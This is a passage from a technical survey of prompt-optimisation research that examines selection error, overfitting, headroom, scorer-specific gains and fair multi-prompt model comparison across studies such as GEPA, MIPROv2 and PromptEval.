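The most striking gap in Chen's study is on IFBench. With GPT-4.1-mini, the control's chosen prompt scored 96.7% on 30 validation items and 51.5% on the test set, a difference of 45 points. Chen calls such gaps a winner's curse, the effect just described, but that effect appears to explain less than half of this one. The control chose among 20 prompts. If all of them had a true accuracy of 51.5%, each validation score would have a standard error of 9.1 points. The best score would then be about 17 points too high even if their errors were independent, and 12 points too high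 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from a difference between the two sets of questions. In Agrawal's version of the task, which Chen follows, the test uses 58 kinds of output rule that don't appear in the training and validation data, so a prompt can handle the familiar rules well and still fail on the new ones. The unoptimised prompt's score on the same 30 items would show how much of the gap existed before any selection.

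*Prompt Optimization as a State-Space Search Problem* (2025) reports a search that raised accuracy on a reasoning task from 40% to 80% on the examples that guided it, but only from 20% to 50% on the test set. The gap between the two sets was already 20 points with the starting prompt and grew to 30, so the final gap alone overstates how much the search overfitted.

On AIME-2025, selection may explain more. The control's prompt for GPT-4.1-mini scored 80% on 15 validation questions and 48% on the test. Choosing the best of 20 equally good prompts on so few questions could add up to 24 points. With Qwen3-8B, Chen also varied the validation set:

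| Validation questions | Validation score | Test score |
|---|---|---|
| First 15 in the list | 73.3% | 46.0% |
| Random 15 | 66.7% | 55.3% |
| All 45 | 55.6% | 53.3% |

The gap nearly disappeared when the control used all 45 questions. A longer search makes the problem worse if the validation set doesn't grow with it. When Chen tripled the control's budget on LiveBench-Math, validation scores rose and test scores fell, leaving gaps between the two of 21 points for one model and 13.5 for the other.

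### How often the best prompt changes

Noise also affects which prompt wins. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*, wrote 20 prompts each for GSM8K and MMLU and tested them on three open models with about 4 to 7 billion parameters. They drew five random subsets of 50, 100 or 200 questions and ranked the prompts on each, always giving all 20 prompts the same questions. The table shows the results with 200 questions:

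| Model and task | Average rank correlation between subsets | Pairs of subsets with the same winner | Different winners in five subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 0.88 | 20% | 3 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM8K | 0.91 | 20% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.67 | 30% | 3 |
| Mistral 7B, MMLU | 0.60 | 0% | 5 |
| Phi-3-mini, MMLU | 0.82 | 30% | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 0.86 | 10% | 4 |

A high rank correlation mostly means that the same prompts score badly on each subset. The good prompts have similar scores, so a few questions can change their order. Their order often matters little to someone who only needs a prompt that works, since the second-best prompt may be almost as good as the best. It matters more for claims that one optimiser is better than another, because those often rest on a difference of a few points between two good prompts.

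Du and colleagues propose choosing the prompt with the highest lower bound instead of the highest average. If a prompt has an average score s̄ over K subsets, with standard deviation σ, its lower bound is

s̄ − σ/√K

so a prompt with steady scores can beat one with a slightly higher but more erratic average. They chose prompts by each rule on four subsets and tested them on the fifth. The lower bound did better in 6 of 18 comparisons, worse in 4 and the same in 8. Its largest gain, from 22.8% to 31.2% for Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, came with standard deviations of about 13 points between subsets. The results therefore give little reason to prefer it to the plain average, although Du and colleagues describe it as consistently equal or better on GSM8K.

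### Thirty training examples

Selection error makes a prompt look better than it is, but a search can also return a prompt that is worse than the original. Singh (2026), in *MAGE*, reports a large loss of this kind. He gave several optimisers 30 training questions from GSM8K-Hard, a set of arithmetic word problems, and tested the resulting prompts on 50 others with GPT-4o-mini. MAGE is his own extension of GEPA, with a memory of earlier attempts, an evaluator that changes during the search, and selection for brevity and safety as well as accuracy. The results are averages over five runs:

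| Prompt | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain starting instruction | 62.4% |
| General step-by-step instruction | 68.0% |
| Structured instruction for mathematics | 70.0% |
| GEPA's prompt | 34.0% |
| MAGE's prompt | 46.4% |

Both optimisers started from the plain instruction and made it worse, while two fixed prompts improved on it without using any training data. Singh attributes the loss to overfitting. With so few examples, a cluster of similar mistakes can fill the feedback, and the rewritten prompt then corrects those mistakes but does worse on everything else. In one GEPA run, training accuracy rose from 33.3% to 40.0%, which is two more questions out of 30.

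The size of the effect is open to doubt. The plain instruction scored about 33% on the training questions and 62% on the test questions, a difference that chance would rarely produce, so Singh may have scored or run the two sets differently. He also used his own version of GEPA. He cites agreement with the original paper's results as evidence that it works properly, but Agrawal's six tasks don't include GSM8K-Hard. The loss did not recur on a set of logic problems, where GEPA's prompts and the starting prompt both scored 79.2%, or on arithmetic with Llama 3.1 8B, where GEPA's prompts scored 71.1% and the starting prompt about 70%.

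The good results of the fixed prompts don't depend on how Singh implemented GEPA. He also ran MIPROv2 from a step-by-step prompt, which scored 71.1% before optimisation and 68.9% afterwards. MIPROv2 did not improve on its starting prompt, but the 2.2-point drop isn't evidence that it did harm, because the scores had standard deviations of 8 to 11 points between runs.

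## When optimised prompts beat a plain instruction

A prompt optimiser can raise a score only if some other prompt works better than the one it starts from. The improvement that a better prompt could still produce for a given model and task is called headroom. If t₀ is the baseline prompt and t* the best possible prompt, then

headroom = A(m, t*, X) − A(m, t₀, X)

Nobody knows the best prompt, t*, so nobody can measure headroom directly. Apart from noise, the gain a search achieves on fresh test questions is a lower limit on the headroom. Headroom also depends on the baseline, so a large gain may mean only that the search began with a poor prompt.

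### Gains on one task in four

In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared six optimisers, including APE and one of their own, with a plain zero-shot prompt. They gave each optimiser 20 training questions and let it try about 100 candidate prompts. They ran each one three times on each of four tasks with Claude Haiku 4.5, a mid-priced model, and tested the winning prompts on 100 other questions. In 49% of the 72 runs, the optimised prompt scored below the plain one.

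| Task | Plain prompt | Average of six optimisers | Best optimiser |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.5 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 68.1 | 69.6 |
| XSum | 76.0 | 75.8 | 76.6 |

Optimisation did not necessarily do harm in the 49% of runs that scored below the old prompt. If the new prompts had been exactly as good as the old one, noise alone would have put about half the runs below it. The average losses were also under 1 point. The 49% combines tasks with different results. All six optimisers gained on HelpSteer2, by up to 6.8 points, so most of the 35 losing runs must come from the other three tasks, where as many as 65% of runs lost.

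HelpSteer2 requires the model to assess text against a rubric and return the result as JSON. Haiku can do this, but by default it writes ordinary prose. The three optimisers that scored above 74 all arrived at the same output structure. The other tasks accept free text, which Haiku produces anyway, so a better prompt had little to correct. The pattern reversed on Amazon Nova Lite, a cheaper model. Only one optimiser improved its HelpSteer2 score, by 2.1 points, while four improved its Feedback-Bench score. On Haiku, only one optimiser had improved the Feedback-Bench score.

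With only twenty training questions, candidate scores were too noisy to identify the better prompts reliably. The methods that repeatedly revise prompts also overfitted, with training scores up to 5.6 points above their test scores. APE, which doesn't revise prompts, showed no such gap. Zhang and colleagues reply that most users have no more labelled data than this. That is a fair point about practice, but the results don't show how the same optimisers would perform with several hundred examples.

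MIPROv2 searches over combinations of prompts on the assumption that the best prompt for one step of a system depends on the prompts for the other steps. The study also tested this assumption, by writing ten prompts for each step of a two-step system and running all 100 pairs on 30 questions, for three tasks and two models. The interaction between the two prompts accounted for 0.2% to 2.2% of the variance in scores, no more than chance would produce. Choosing the best prompt for each step separately gave a score within 3.3 points of the best pair's in every case. The results might differ for longer systems, or ones in which a later step feeds back into an earlier one.

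### Checking for headroom before a search

Zhang and colleagues propose a headroom test that takes about ten minutes and costs about $5. The user writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts, scores them and the plain prompt on 20 held-out questions, and compares the best candidate with the plain prompt. If the best candidate leads by more than 2 points, they recommend searching for a better prompt with simple generate-and-select. Otherwise, they recommend keeping the plain prompt.

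The paper reports that the threshold perfectly separates HelpSteer2 from the other three tasks. The supporting gains, 6.8 points for HelpSteer2 and 1.1, 0.7 and 0.6 for the others, are the best results of the full searches on 100 test questions. With only 20 questions, selection error could easily produce a 2-point lead. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across questions and a correlation of 0.8 between prompts, the best of ten equally good prompts would beat the plain one by about 3 points on average, and the best of twenty by almost 4, so the test would often indicate headroom where there is none.

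Retesting only the winning prompt and the plain prompt on new questions removes this bias. Under the same assumptions, reducing the standard error of the difference to 1 point would take about 160 questions. That is still much less compute than a full search, but eight times as many questions as the test requires.

### What a better prompt can supply

In *Compile as Hypothesis*, Yang and Li (2026) classify the room for improvement in a model's score by what the model lacks: knowledge, space to write its answer, or a correct understanding of the required format. They argue that a prompt can help only with format. In their main tests, on the reasoning model qwen3.8-flash, none of the four kinds of optimiser produced a significant gain. On a financial-analysis task, for example, GEPA changed the score by 0.24 points.

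Yang and Li tested knowledge with GPQA-Diamond and a selection from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. On 190 GPQA questions, five set-ups scored between 85.3% and 86.8%, and the reflective search accepted none of its rewrites in 28 rounds. On Humanity's Last Exam, GEPA filled its prompt with rules about chemical notation and physics approximations, which didn't help on the test questions. To test output length, they limited responses to 150 tokens. The score fell to 15%, and no optimiser raised it.

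These null results vary in strength. By default, the study used 20 test examples and one random seed. On one test from Humanity's Last Exam, every set-up answered two or three of 30 questions correctly, so only a very large improvement would have been detectable. The GPQA result is firmer, with a standard error of about 2.5 points on each score.

The claim about knowledge is also too broad. A prompt can supply facts that the test questions share, as GEPA's did with the category names in Banking77, but it can't help much on an exam where every question needs a different fact. HelpSteer2 is a clearer example of room to improve scores through formatting than the tasks in Yang and Li's study.

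Some of Yang and Li's searches lowered scores sharply. With one version of their optimiser, which began by applying general rules about the model's strengths and weaknesses, the score on the financial task fell from 67% to about 13% in three of five runs. Keeping the starting prompt among the candidates guards against this. Yang and Li tried an elaborate rule for deciding when to fall back on the starting prompt, but choosing the prompt with the best validation score worked better, winning in 47 of 77 cases against 37 for the elaborate rule (some were ties).

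A change in the service can also look like an effect of the prompt. The same prompt scored 87.3% on GPQA-Diamond one day and 65.0% about 48 hours later, a drop Yang and Li attribute to a change on the provider's side. In other runs, a commercial gateway silently sent requests for gpt-6 to a different model during outages. Yang and Li therefore compare prompts using only scores from the same day, and check the model name returned with every response.

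### Learning the scoring rules

The one large gain in the study came from GEPA on OpenAI's gpt-6, again on financial analysis. Part of it came from learning how the scorer awards points. After reading feedback on failed answers, GEPA's rewriting model added a block of style rules to the prompt. They required the summary to follow one of two templates, named the keys for each financial metric, and warned that violations would score zero. All of this matched the scoring program's own criteria. Yang and Li then removed the block and tested the prompt again:

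| Prompt | Score | Accuracy part of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting prompt | 70.4% | 41% |
| GEPA's prompt | 84.4% | 68.7% |
| GEPA's prompt without the style rules | 80.9% | 61.7% |

By this measure, 3.5 of the 14 points came from reconstructing the rubric and 10.5 from better instructions, such as the order of calculations and the meaning of accounting terms. (The paper also gives GEPA's score as 89.1%, which would make the gain almost 19 points. It doesn't explain the higher figure, and both the stated gain and its division into two parts match 84.4%.)

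The split is rough. On 20 examples, 3.5 points is less than one example. Yang and Li also count everything outside the style block as real improvement, although the same feedback shaped the rest of the prompt. Whether the style rules are cheating depends on why the rubric rewards those templates. If users need them, the starting prompt should have mentioned them, but if they only make scoring easier, the 3.5 points don't reflect better financial analysis.

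Classification tasks have hidden rules too, set by the habits of the people who labelled the data. *FLARE* (Sundararaman, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) introduces an optimiser of the same name and tests it on GoEmotions, a set of short social-media comments with 28 possible emotion labels. The optimiser shows a strong model the prompt's answers on all the validation examples, marks the wrong ones and asks for a corrected prompt, repeating this up to 40 times. With GPT-5.1, it raised F1, here computed on labels instead of words, from 37.5% to 52.7% on 5,408 test comments. GEPA reached 43.6%, and an OpenAI tool that rewrites prompts according to general good practice reached 47.8%.

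Much of FLARE's gain probably came from rules in its final prompt that describe the annotators' conventions. One rule says that exaggerated fan praise counts as neutral "in this dataset", so a comment calling someone "such a legendary icon" should not get the label "admiration". Other rules set out when a question expresses curiosity and when it is neutral. Skill at recognising emotions would not reveal these conventions, but somebody who had studied the labelled comments could write similar rules by hand.

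The prompt also lists exact comments with their labels, under a heading with an instruction to memorise them. These entries help only if the same comments turn up again. They also make the validation score useless as a guide to test performance. At the iteration that produced the final prompt, the optimiser found no errors left on the validation set, but the test score was 52.7%. With GPT-5.1, FLARE did best with 100 validation examples and scored between 50% and 51% with 200 to 1,000.

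### Room to reason before answering

The largest effect of a prompt change in these studies came from swapping two lines. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection in the Dark*, examined a starting prompt for GSM8K that GEPA's developers had published. It asks for a JSON object with two fields, the final answer and then the step-by-step solution. A language model writes from left to right, so it has to commit itself to an answer before it has worked anything out. With Qwen3-4B, a small model whose built-in reasoning the researchers had switched off, this was very costly:

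| Starting prompt | Unoptimised | After GEPA | After VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer field first | 23.8% | 13.5% | 87.6% |
| Solution field first | 85.6% | 86.5% | 87.3% |
| One sentence, with an answer field only | 20.7% | 21.7% | 85.7% |

Swapping the fields by hand, so that the model wrote its solution before its answer, gained 62 points, but GEPA never tried this. Its rewriting model attributed the errors to weak arithmetic or careless reading, and added advice about discounts, round trips and checking calculations. All of this advice applied to the solution, which the tested model was still writing after its answer, too late to use.

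The fall to 13.5% is less certain than the failure to recover, because it comes from a single run. When GPT-4o-mini rewrote the prompts in place of Qwen3-8B, the final score was 23.4%, almost the same as the starting score. GEPA's best candidate in the original run had also scored 38% on 50 validation questions, and selection error alone cannot explain such a large gap from the test score.

VISTA, Liu and colleagues' own optimiser, asks a model to name possible faults in the prompt, mostly from a fixed list, and tests a rewrite for each. The first fault on the list is an output format that puts the answer before the reasoning. Without the list, VISTA scored 23.0%. Its success with the list therefore shows the value of knowing about this fault in advance, and a person with that list could have checked the prompt in a minute.

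GEPA can repair other bad prompts. *ESPO* (2026), a study of another optimiser by its developers, started every method from a deliberately weak prompt. The tweet prompt, for instance, told the model to lean towards "negative". Average accuracy on seven datasets rose from 31.1% to 70.9% with GEPA and to 74.7% with ESPO, but fell to 29.7% when demonstrations were added to the bad instruction. A misleading sentence is easy to identify from the mistakes it causes, which may be why these optimisers could find it. But most of a 40-point gain like this reflects how bad the starting prompt was, and deleting the misleading sentence might have achieved much of it.

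### Requirements outside the score

Optimisers can also discover on their own that reasoning before answering helps, but the resulting prompts may break other instructions. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) ran a preregistered study, with hypotheses and tests fixed before the main runs. Their starting prompt for HotpotQA told Claude Haiku 4.5 to return only a JSON object, cite the paragraphs it relied on, decline to answer if the evidence was missing, and keep answers to 20 words. The optimisers' score measured only whether the answer exactly matched the reference.

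For each unscored requirement, they compared responses under the old and new prompts:

net regression = (new violations − repaired violations) / number of test items

On HotpotQA, GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad all raised accuracy a great deal, and all appeared to damage the citations. Han and Kim had limited responses to 200 tokens. When they looked at the new violations, nearly all came from responses that had reached this limit before any JSON appeared. The new prompts led Haiku to reason at length first, and a response without a readable answer counted as breaking every requirement. They then tested the same prompts with a limit of 1,024 tokens:

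| HotpotQA | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200 tokens | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| Exact match, 1,024 tokens | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| No readable answer, 200 tokens | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| No readable answer, 1,024 tokens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Net regression in citations, 200 tokens | | +22.3 points | +41.6 points | +10.7 points |
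| Net regression in citations, 1,024 tokens | | −3.6 points | −3.3 points | −2.2 points |

With the longer token limit, the optimised prompts produced slightly better citations than the original prompt, and MIPROv2 went from the weakest optimiser to the strongest. The preregistered result that optimisation breaks unscored requirements therefore holds at the 200-token limit but not at the longer one. Han and Kim make clear that the analysis explaining this was post hoc.

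The one remaining violation was that between 26% and 62% of responses put reasoning before the JSON, although the prompts still asked for only JSON. The original prompt didn't produce clean JSON either, because Haiku usually wrapped the object in a code fence. Software can easily strip a fence, but handling a paragraph of reasoning requires a more tolerant program, and the reasoning uses more tokens.

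Han and Kim also tried giving a score of zero to any response that broke a requirement during the search. The share of strictly valid JSON from GEPA's prompts rose from 19% to 74%, but accuracy at 200 tokens fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt.

The optimisers found the benefit of reasoning in this study, but GEPA missed it on GSM8K in the other. One likely reason is that different models rewrote the prompts, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in this study and Qwen3-8B or GPT-4o-mini in the other. Chang and Chen's finding that a stronger teacher can replace part of the search is consistent with this explanation. The accuracy gains also depended on the task. On IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, the starting prompt already scored 90.8%, and no optimiser changed that by more than a percentage point.

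### Prompts written by experts

Most of these baselines are a sentence or two. Smartling, a translation company, compared GEPA with prompts that its specialists had written. Sánchez-Torrón, Akselrod and Rauchwerk (2026), in *To Write or to Automate Linguistic Prompts, That Is the Question*, tested five models on translating, correcting a translation to fit a client's glossary, and finding errors in translations. They ran each model with the expert prompt, with a minimal task description, and with GEPA's revision of the minimal description. For translation into ten languages, these were the average BLEU scores, which measure overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100:

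| Model | Expert prompt | Minimal description | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 58.2 | 59.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.6 | 55.6 | 56.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.8 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.8 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 46.1 | 48.0 | 47.3 |

GEPA scored 0.1 to 1.1 points higher than the minimal description on four of the five models. It scored higher than the expert prompt on three models and lower on two, but of these differences, only the expert prompt's lead on Gemini was significant. The choice of prompt mattered little overall. The gap of about 10 points between Qwen and the other models was far larger than any gap between prompts.

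On the other tasks, GEPA tended to improve some parts of the result. Its prompts got more of the required glossary terms into the text, with significant gains for several models. GPT-4.1-mini, for example, went from 77% to 91% in one three-stage system. But the corrected translations were no closer to the human versions overall. In error detection with a single prompt, the expert version was best on all five models at noticing that a translation contained an error, significantly so on three. GEPA's prompts were often better at naming the type of error. When the researchers split the work into two steps, GEPA's prompts also detected errors better on four of the five models.

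Sánchez-Torrón and colleagues point out that GEPA and the experts had different resources. GEPA used labelled training and validation sets totalling 60% of the data, while the experts in principle needed no labels. GEPA also ran in the mode that uses the fewest resources, and the experts wrote no demonstrations. GEPA started from the minimal description each time, so the study doesn't show whether it could have improved the experts' prompts.

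### Eight models and six optimisers on chess puzzles

Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, compared more models on a task with plenty of room for improvement. They used 559 puzzles for optimisation and another 559 for testing. The model receives a position as text, with a list of the legal moves, and solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the reference solution. All searches started from a single sentence telling the model to find the best move, plus formatting instructions. Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed the new prompts. The table gives the average of three runs, with the best of six optimisers for each model:

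| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimiser | Change | Significant gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.8% | SIMBA, 5.9% | +0.1 | No |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | GEPA, 9.3% | +2.0 | Yes |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | GEPA, 10.4% | +2.0 | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | GEPA, 12.3% | +0.7 | No |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | GEPA, 16.3% | +1.8 | Yes |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | SIMBA, 33.9% | +7.6 | Yes |
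| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | None | 0 | No |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.9% | SIMBA, 32.7% | +0.8 | No |

SIMBA compares a model's successful and failed attempts, then adds rules or solved puzzles to the prompt. The solved puzzles seem to explain most of Flash Lite's gain. The four optimisers that added them to its prompt gained 6.1 to 7.6 points, while COPRO, which only rewrites the instruction, gained 2.8 and GEPA gained 0.7. But solved puzzles can also lower scores. The simplest of the four optimisers, which only collects puzzles the model has solved, lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score from 31.7% to 23.2%, a loss larger than the best gain in the study.

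The researchers did not adjust their significance tests for the number of comparisons. In their tables, 43 combinations of model and optimiser produced a changed prompt, and 14 of these showed a gain that was significant at the 5% level. If no new prompt had made any difference, about two would have reached significance by chance, so most of the 14 gains are probably real. The DeepSeek gain is the most doubtful, because only one of its six optimisers produced a significant result.

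The tests also account only for variation between runs on the same puzzles. If a model's results under two prompts have a correlation of 0.6, the choice of puzzles alone gives DeepSeek's gain of 1.8 points (ten puzzles) a standard error of about 1.4 points. Flash Lite's gain of 7.6 points would still be more than four times its standard error.

Lesort and colleagues chose the minimal starting prompt to see what each optimiser could find from the same point. They don't claim that the results beat a careful human prompt. Adding a few solved puzzles to Flash Lite's prompt by hand might have raised its score nearly as much as SIMBA did.

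The gains also didn't extend far beyond the task. Three of the improved models played short games against the chess engine Stockfish, but their moves weren't significantly better than before. Flash Lite's average loss per move went from 56 to 53 hundredths of a pawn, well within the variation between runs.

### Using a prompt on another model

Optimisation takes less computation if one search can serve several models. Lesort and colleagues took the best prompt from each of seven models and ran it on the others. The optimised prompt beat the plain instruction in 31 of 49 prompt-model pairs, did worse in 16 and tied in two. They chose each prompt by its score on the test puzzles, so some of the improvement may reflect luck with those particular puzzles.

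The prompt for Flash Lite produced the largest gain on its own model but transferred worst, lowering the scores of five of the seven other models. The most portable prompt came from Jev 1.13, a system that picks from the legal moves without writing any text. It raised the scores of all seven other models by 0.2 to 3.1 points. DeepSeek V4 Pro reached 17.6% with it, higher than with any prompt optimised on DeepSeek directly. A prompt that gives general advice on a task should transfer better than one tailored to a single model, which would also fit the good transfer of GEPA's long explanatory prompts in Agrawal's experiments.

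A fault in a prompt can also go unnoticed on a strong model but show up on a weaker one. Liu and colleagues took a faulty GSM8K prompt, which put the answer field first, optimised it on GPT-4.1-mini, and then tested it on Qwen3-4B. GEPA's optimised version scored 22.7% on Qwen3-4B, no better than the original prompt.

Yang and Li evolved a prompt structure on mathematics and then tested it on extracting information from contracts. It scored 97.8%, almost the same as the unoptimised prompt's 97.7%. Its 79-point lead over a new search on that task arose because the new search had collapsed to 18.5%.

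### Which changes help which tasks

Researchers usually test an optimised prompt as a whole, so they can't tell which of its changes mattered. In *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't*, Gong and Wen (2026) looked at single steps in the optimisers' search. They collected the logs of MIPROv2, TextGrad and GEPA on 11 benchmarks and five models. For the main analysis, they used 2,095 pairs of consecutive prompts from MIPROv2. GPT-4o rated every prompt from 1 to 10 on features such as clarity, irrelevant material and encouragement to monitor one's own reasoning. Gong and Wen then compared the change in accuracy after revisions that raised a feature's rating with the change after revisions that did not.

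A plain comparison would mislead, because optimisers make different edits in different circumstances. Gong and Wen therefore weighted each revision. Let e(x) be the estimated probability that a revision increases the feature, given the state x of the earlier prompt (its length, its score and so on), and let P be the share of all revisions that increase it. The weights are

P / e(x) for revisions that increased the feature

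(1 − P) / (1 − e(x)) for the others

Suppose 40% of all revisions add advice on checking one's work, but 80% of revisions to low-scoring prompts do. Among the revisions to low-scoring prompts, those that add the advice get a weight of 0.5 and the rest get a weight of 3. These weights keep low-scoring prompts from being overrepresented among the revisions that add the advice.

The analysis covered 12 features across five types of task, for a total of 60 comparisons. Eleven were significant before correction for the number of tests, when about three would be expected by chance, and two remained significant afterwards. Both were for sequential tasks, such as joining the last letters of the words in a list. On these tasks, accuracy was 6.0 points lower for revisions that added irrelevant or redundant material than for other revisions, and 6.2 points higher for those that encouraged the model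 to monitor its reasoning. The second result was less stable when Gong and Wen left out one dataset at a time.

For mathematics, most kinds of added complexity were associated with lower scores, but none of these results remained statistically significant after the correction. Average accuracy on the mathematics benchmarks also started at 97%. Because scores could rise by only 3 points but had much more room to fall, almost any change to the prompt will look harmful on average.

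Gong and Wen call their findings associations because they did not assign the edits at random. An optimiser usually changes several things at once, so a revision that adds self-checking may also reorganise the steps. The optimiser also tends to add such advice after a run of failures. If the earlier prompt scored badly partly through bad luck, the next score will probably be higher whatever the edit was. The weights correct for this only as far as the recorded state of the prompt captures it. Adding the same sentence to randomly chosen prompts would show more clearly whether that sentence affects the score.

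## Comparing models fairly when prompts matter

A better prompt changes the order of two models only if it helps one of them more than the other. That happened on the chess puzzles, where Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite was third of eight models with the plain instruction and first when every model used its best prompt. Both rankings are correct for the prompts used, so whether a comparison is fair depends on its purpose.

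### One prompt, a prompt for each model, or many

Most leaderboards give every model the same prompt. This comparison is useful to a company that wants to replace the model inside existing software without changing anything else. It is also cheap and easy to repeat. *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models* (Aali, Mohsin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers of HELM, the Stanford evaluation package, chose simple prompts partly to encourage models that work without tailored wording. But a shared prompt favours models that saw similar wording in training, and any model the prompt's author tried it on.

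An evaluator can instead optimise the prompt separately for each model and compare the results on new questions. This suits a developer who will tune the prompt anyway and wants to know which model performs best after tuning. *DSPy* (2023), the paper that introduced the software library behind MIPROv2, recommends comparing models using a stated program and prompt optimisation method, so that other people can repeat the run. Separate optimisation favours models that suit the optimiser and any model that gets a longer search than the others.

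The remaining option is to run each model on many prompts and compare the distributions of scores. These distributions show what scores to expect when people phrase the same request differently. This prevents any single wording from deciding the result, but the result still depends on which wordings are chosen. For example, paraphrases written entirely by one company's model may favour models trained on its output.

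Here is an invented case with two models and four prompts:

| Prompt | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 52% |
| 2 | 72% | 66% |
| 3 | 71% | 80% |
| 4 | 71% | 62% |
| Average | 71% | 65% |
| Best | 72% | 80% |

A leads by 6 points on average, but B leads by 8 points when each model uses its best prompt. When both models use the same prompt, A scores higher on three of the four prompts, but an evaluator who happened to choose prompt 3 would report a 9-point lead for B. A developer who can find prompt 3 should choose B, provided its lead holds on new questions. A company whose customers write their own prompts should probably choose A.

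### Average, maximum and combined scores

Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, turned these choices into a set of metrics. If a model scores a₁ to a_K under K prompts, then

average = (a₁ + … + a_K) / K

maximum = the largest of a₁, …, a_K

combined = maximum × (1 − (maximum − average))

They recommend the average for developers presenting a new model and the maximum for those building one application with a fixed template. The combined score is for products such as chatbots, which need good peak performance and must also handle whatever users type. In the example, the combined score is 71% for A and 68% for B.

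The combined score can fall when someone finds a better prompt for the same model. Suppose a model averages 50% over a large set of prompts and scores 75% with its best prompt, which gives a combined score of 56%. If someone adds a prompt that raises the best score to 90% and the average barely moves, the combined score falls to 54%. The model is no worse, so a leaderboard that uses this metric should also show the average and best-prompt scores.

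To see how much the choice of metric matters, Mizrahi and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo paraphrase the instructions for 25 tasks. Ten came from LMENTRY, a set of elementary language exercises such as writing a word without a given letter, and 15 from BIG-bench Hard, a harder collection. A team member removed the faulty paraphrases, leaving roughly 200 per task. They tested up to 16 open instruction-tuned models with no worked examples in the prompts, and later added 14 more tasks with paraphrases written by people.

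On most tasks, the top three models under the original instruction were not the top three by average or maximum score. In one rhyming task, Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B tied for the highest maximum score, 74%, but averaged only 17% and 15%. The original instructions also suited some models better than others. With them, Alpaca-13B scored more than one standard deviation above its own average on seven of the ten LMENTRY tasks, while MPT-7B scored more than one standard deviation below its average on three.

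Mizrahi and colleagues measured the agreement between prompts with Kendall's W. Let m prompts each rank n models, and let Rᵢ be the sum of model i's ranks, with mean R̄. Then

W = 12 × [(R₁ − R̄)² + … + (Rₙ − R̄)²] / (m²(n³ − n))

If two prompts rank three models in the same order, the rank sums are 2, 4 and 6, and Kendall's W, a measure of agreement between rankings, is 1. If the second prompt reverses the order, all three sums are 4 and W is 0. With hundreds of prompts, W is almost the same as the average Spearman correlation between the rankings from each pair of prompts. W ranged from 0.27 to 0.54 on the LMENTRY tasks and from 0.63 to 0.87 on BIG-bench Hard.

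These values are a better guide than the study's most dramatic cases, which are the most extreme of the 19,900 pairs that 200 paraphrases make. On one BIG-bench Hard task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another, and 15 of the 25 tasks had at least one pair of paraphrases that ranked most pairs of models in opposite orders. The small test sets, with at most 100 questions per task, also lower W. However, some of the effects are far too large to be explained by test set size. Changing "contain" to "have" in an instruction to write a word without a certain letter cut Falcon-7B's score from 81% to 19%.

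The number of questions matters most for the maximum score across prompts. With 100 questions, accuracy near 50% and a correlation of 0.5 between prompts' scores, selection error alone would lift the best of 200 equally good prompts about 10 points above its true level. Mizrahi and colleagues advise developers to retest the winning prompt on new examples. The average needs less care, because removing faulty paraphrases barely changed the model rankings. An evaluator may therefore not have to check hundreds of paraphrases by hand. Other benchmarks have since adopted these metrics, including *Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian-language benchmark.

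### PromptEval: a hundred prompts for the price of two

Running 100 prompts on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions takes about 1.4 million answers per model. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced PromptEval, a method that collects a small share of those answers and estimates the rest. It adapts statistical methods used in school exams to compare pupils who may have answered different questions.

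The method gives each prompt i a strength θᵢ and each question j a difficulty βⱼ. The probability of a correct answer is

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

A prompt with a strength of 0.5 has an 82% chance on an easy question with difficulty −1 and an 18% chance on a hard one with difficulty 2. PromptEval chooses the strengths and difficulties that best fit the observed answers, which amounts to an ordinary logistic regression and takes seconds on a laptop. It then estimates the score of each prompt as

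s × (accuracy on the questions it has tried) + (1 − s) × (average predicted probability on the others)

where s is the share of questions tried. Suppose a prompt has answered 4 of 100 questions and got 3 right. Its raw score is 75%, but if those four questions were easy and the model predicts 62% on the other 96, the estimate is 62.5%.

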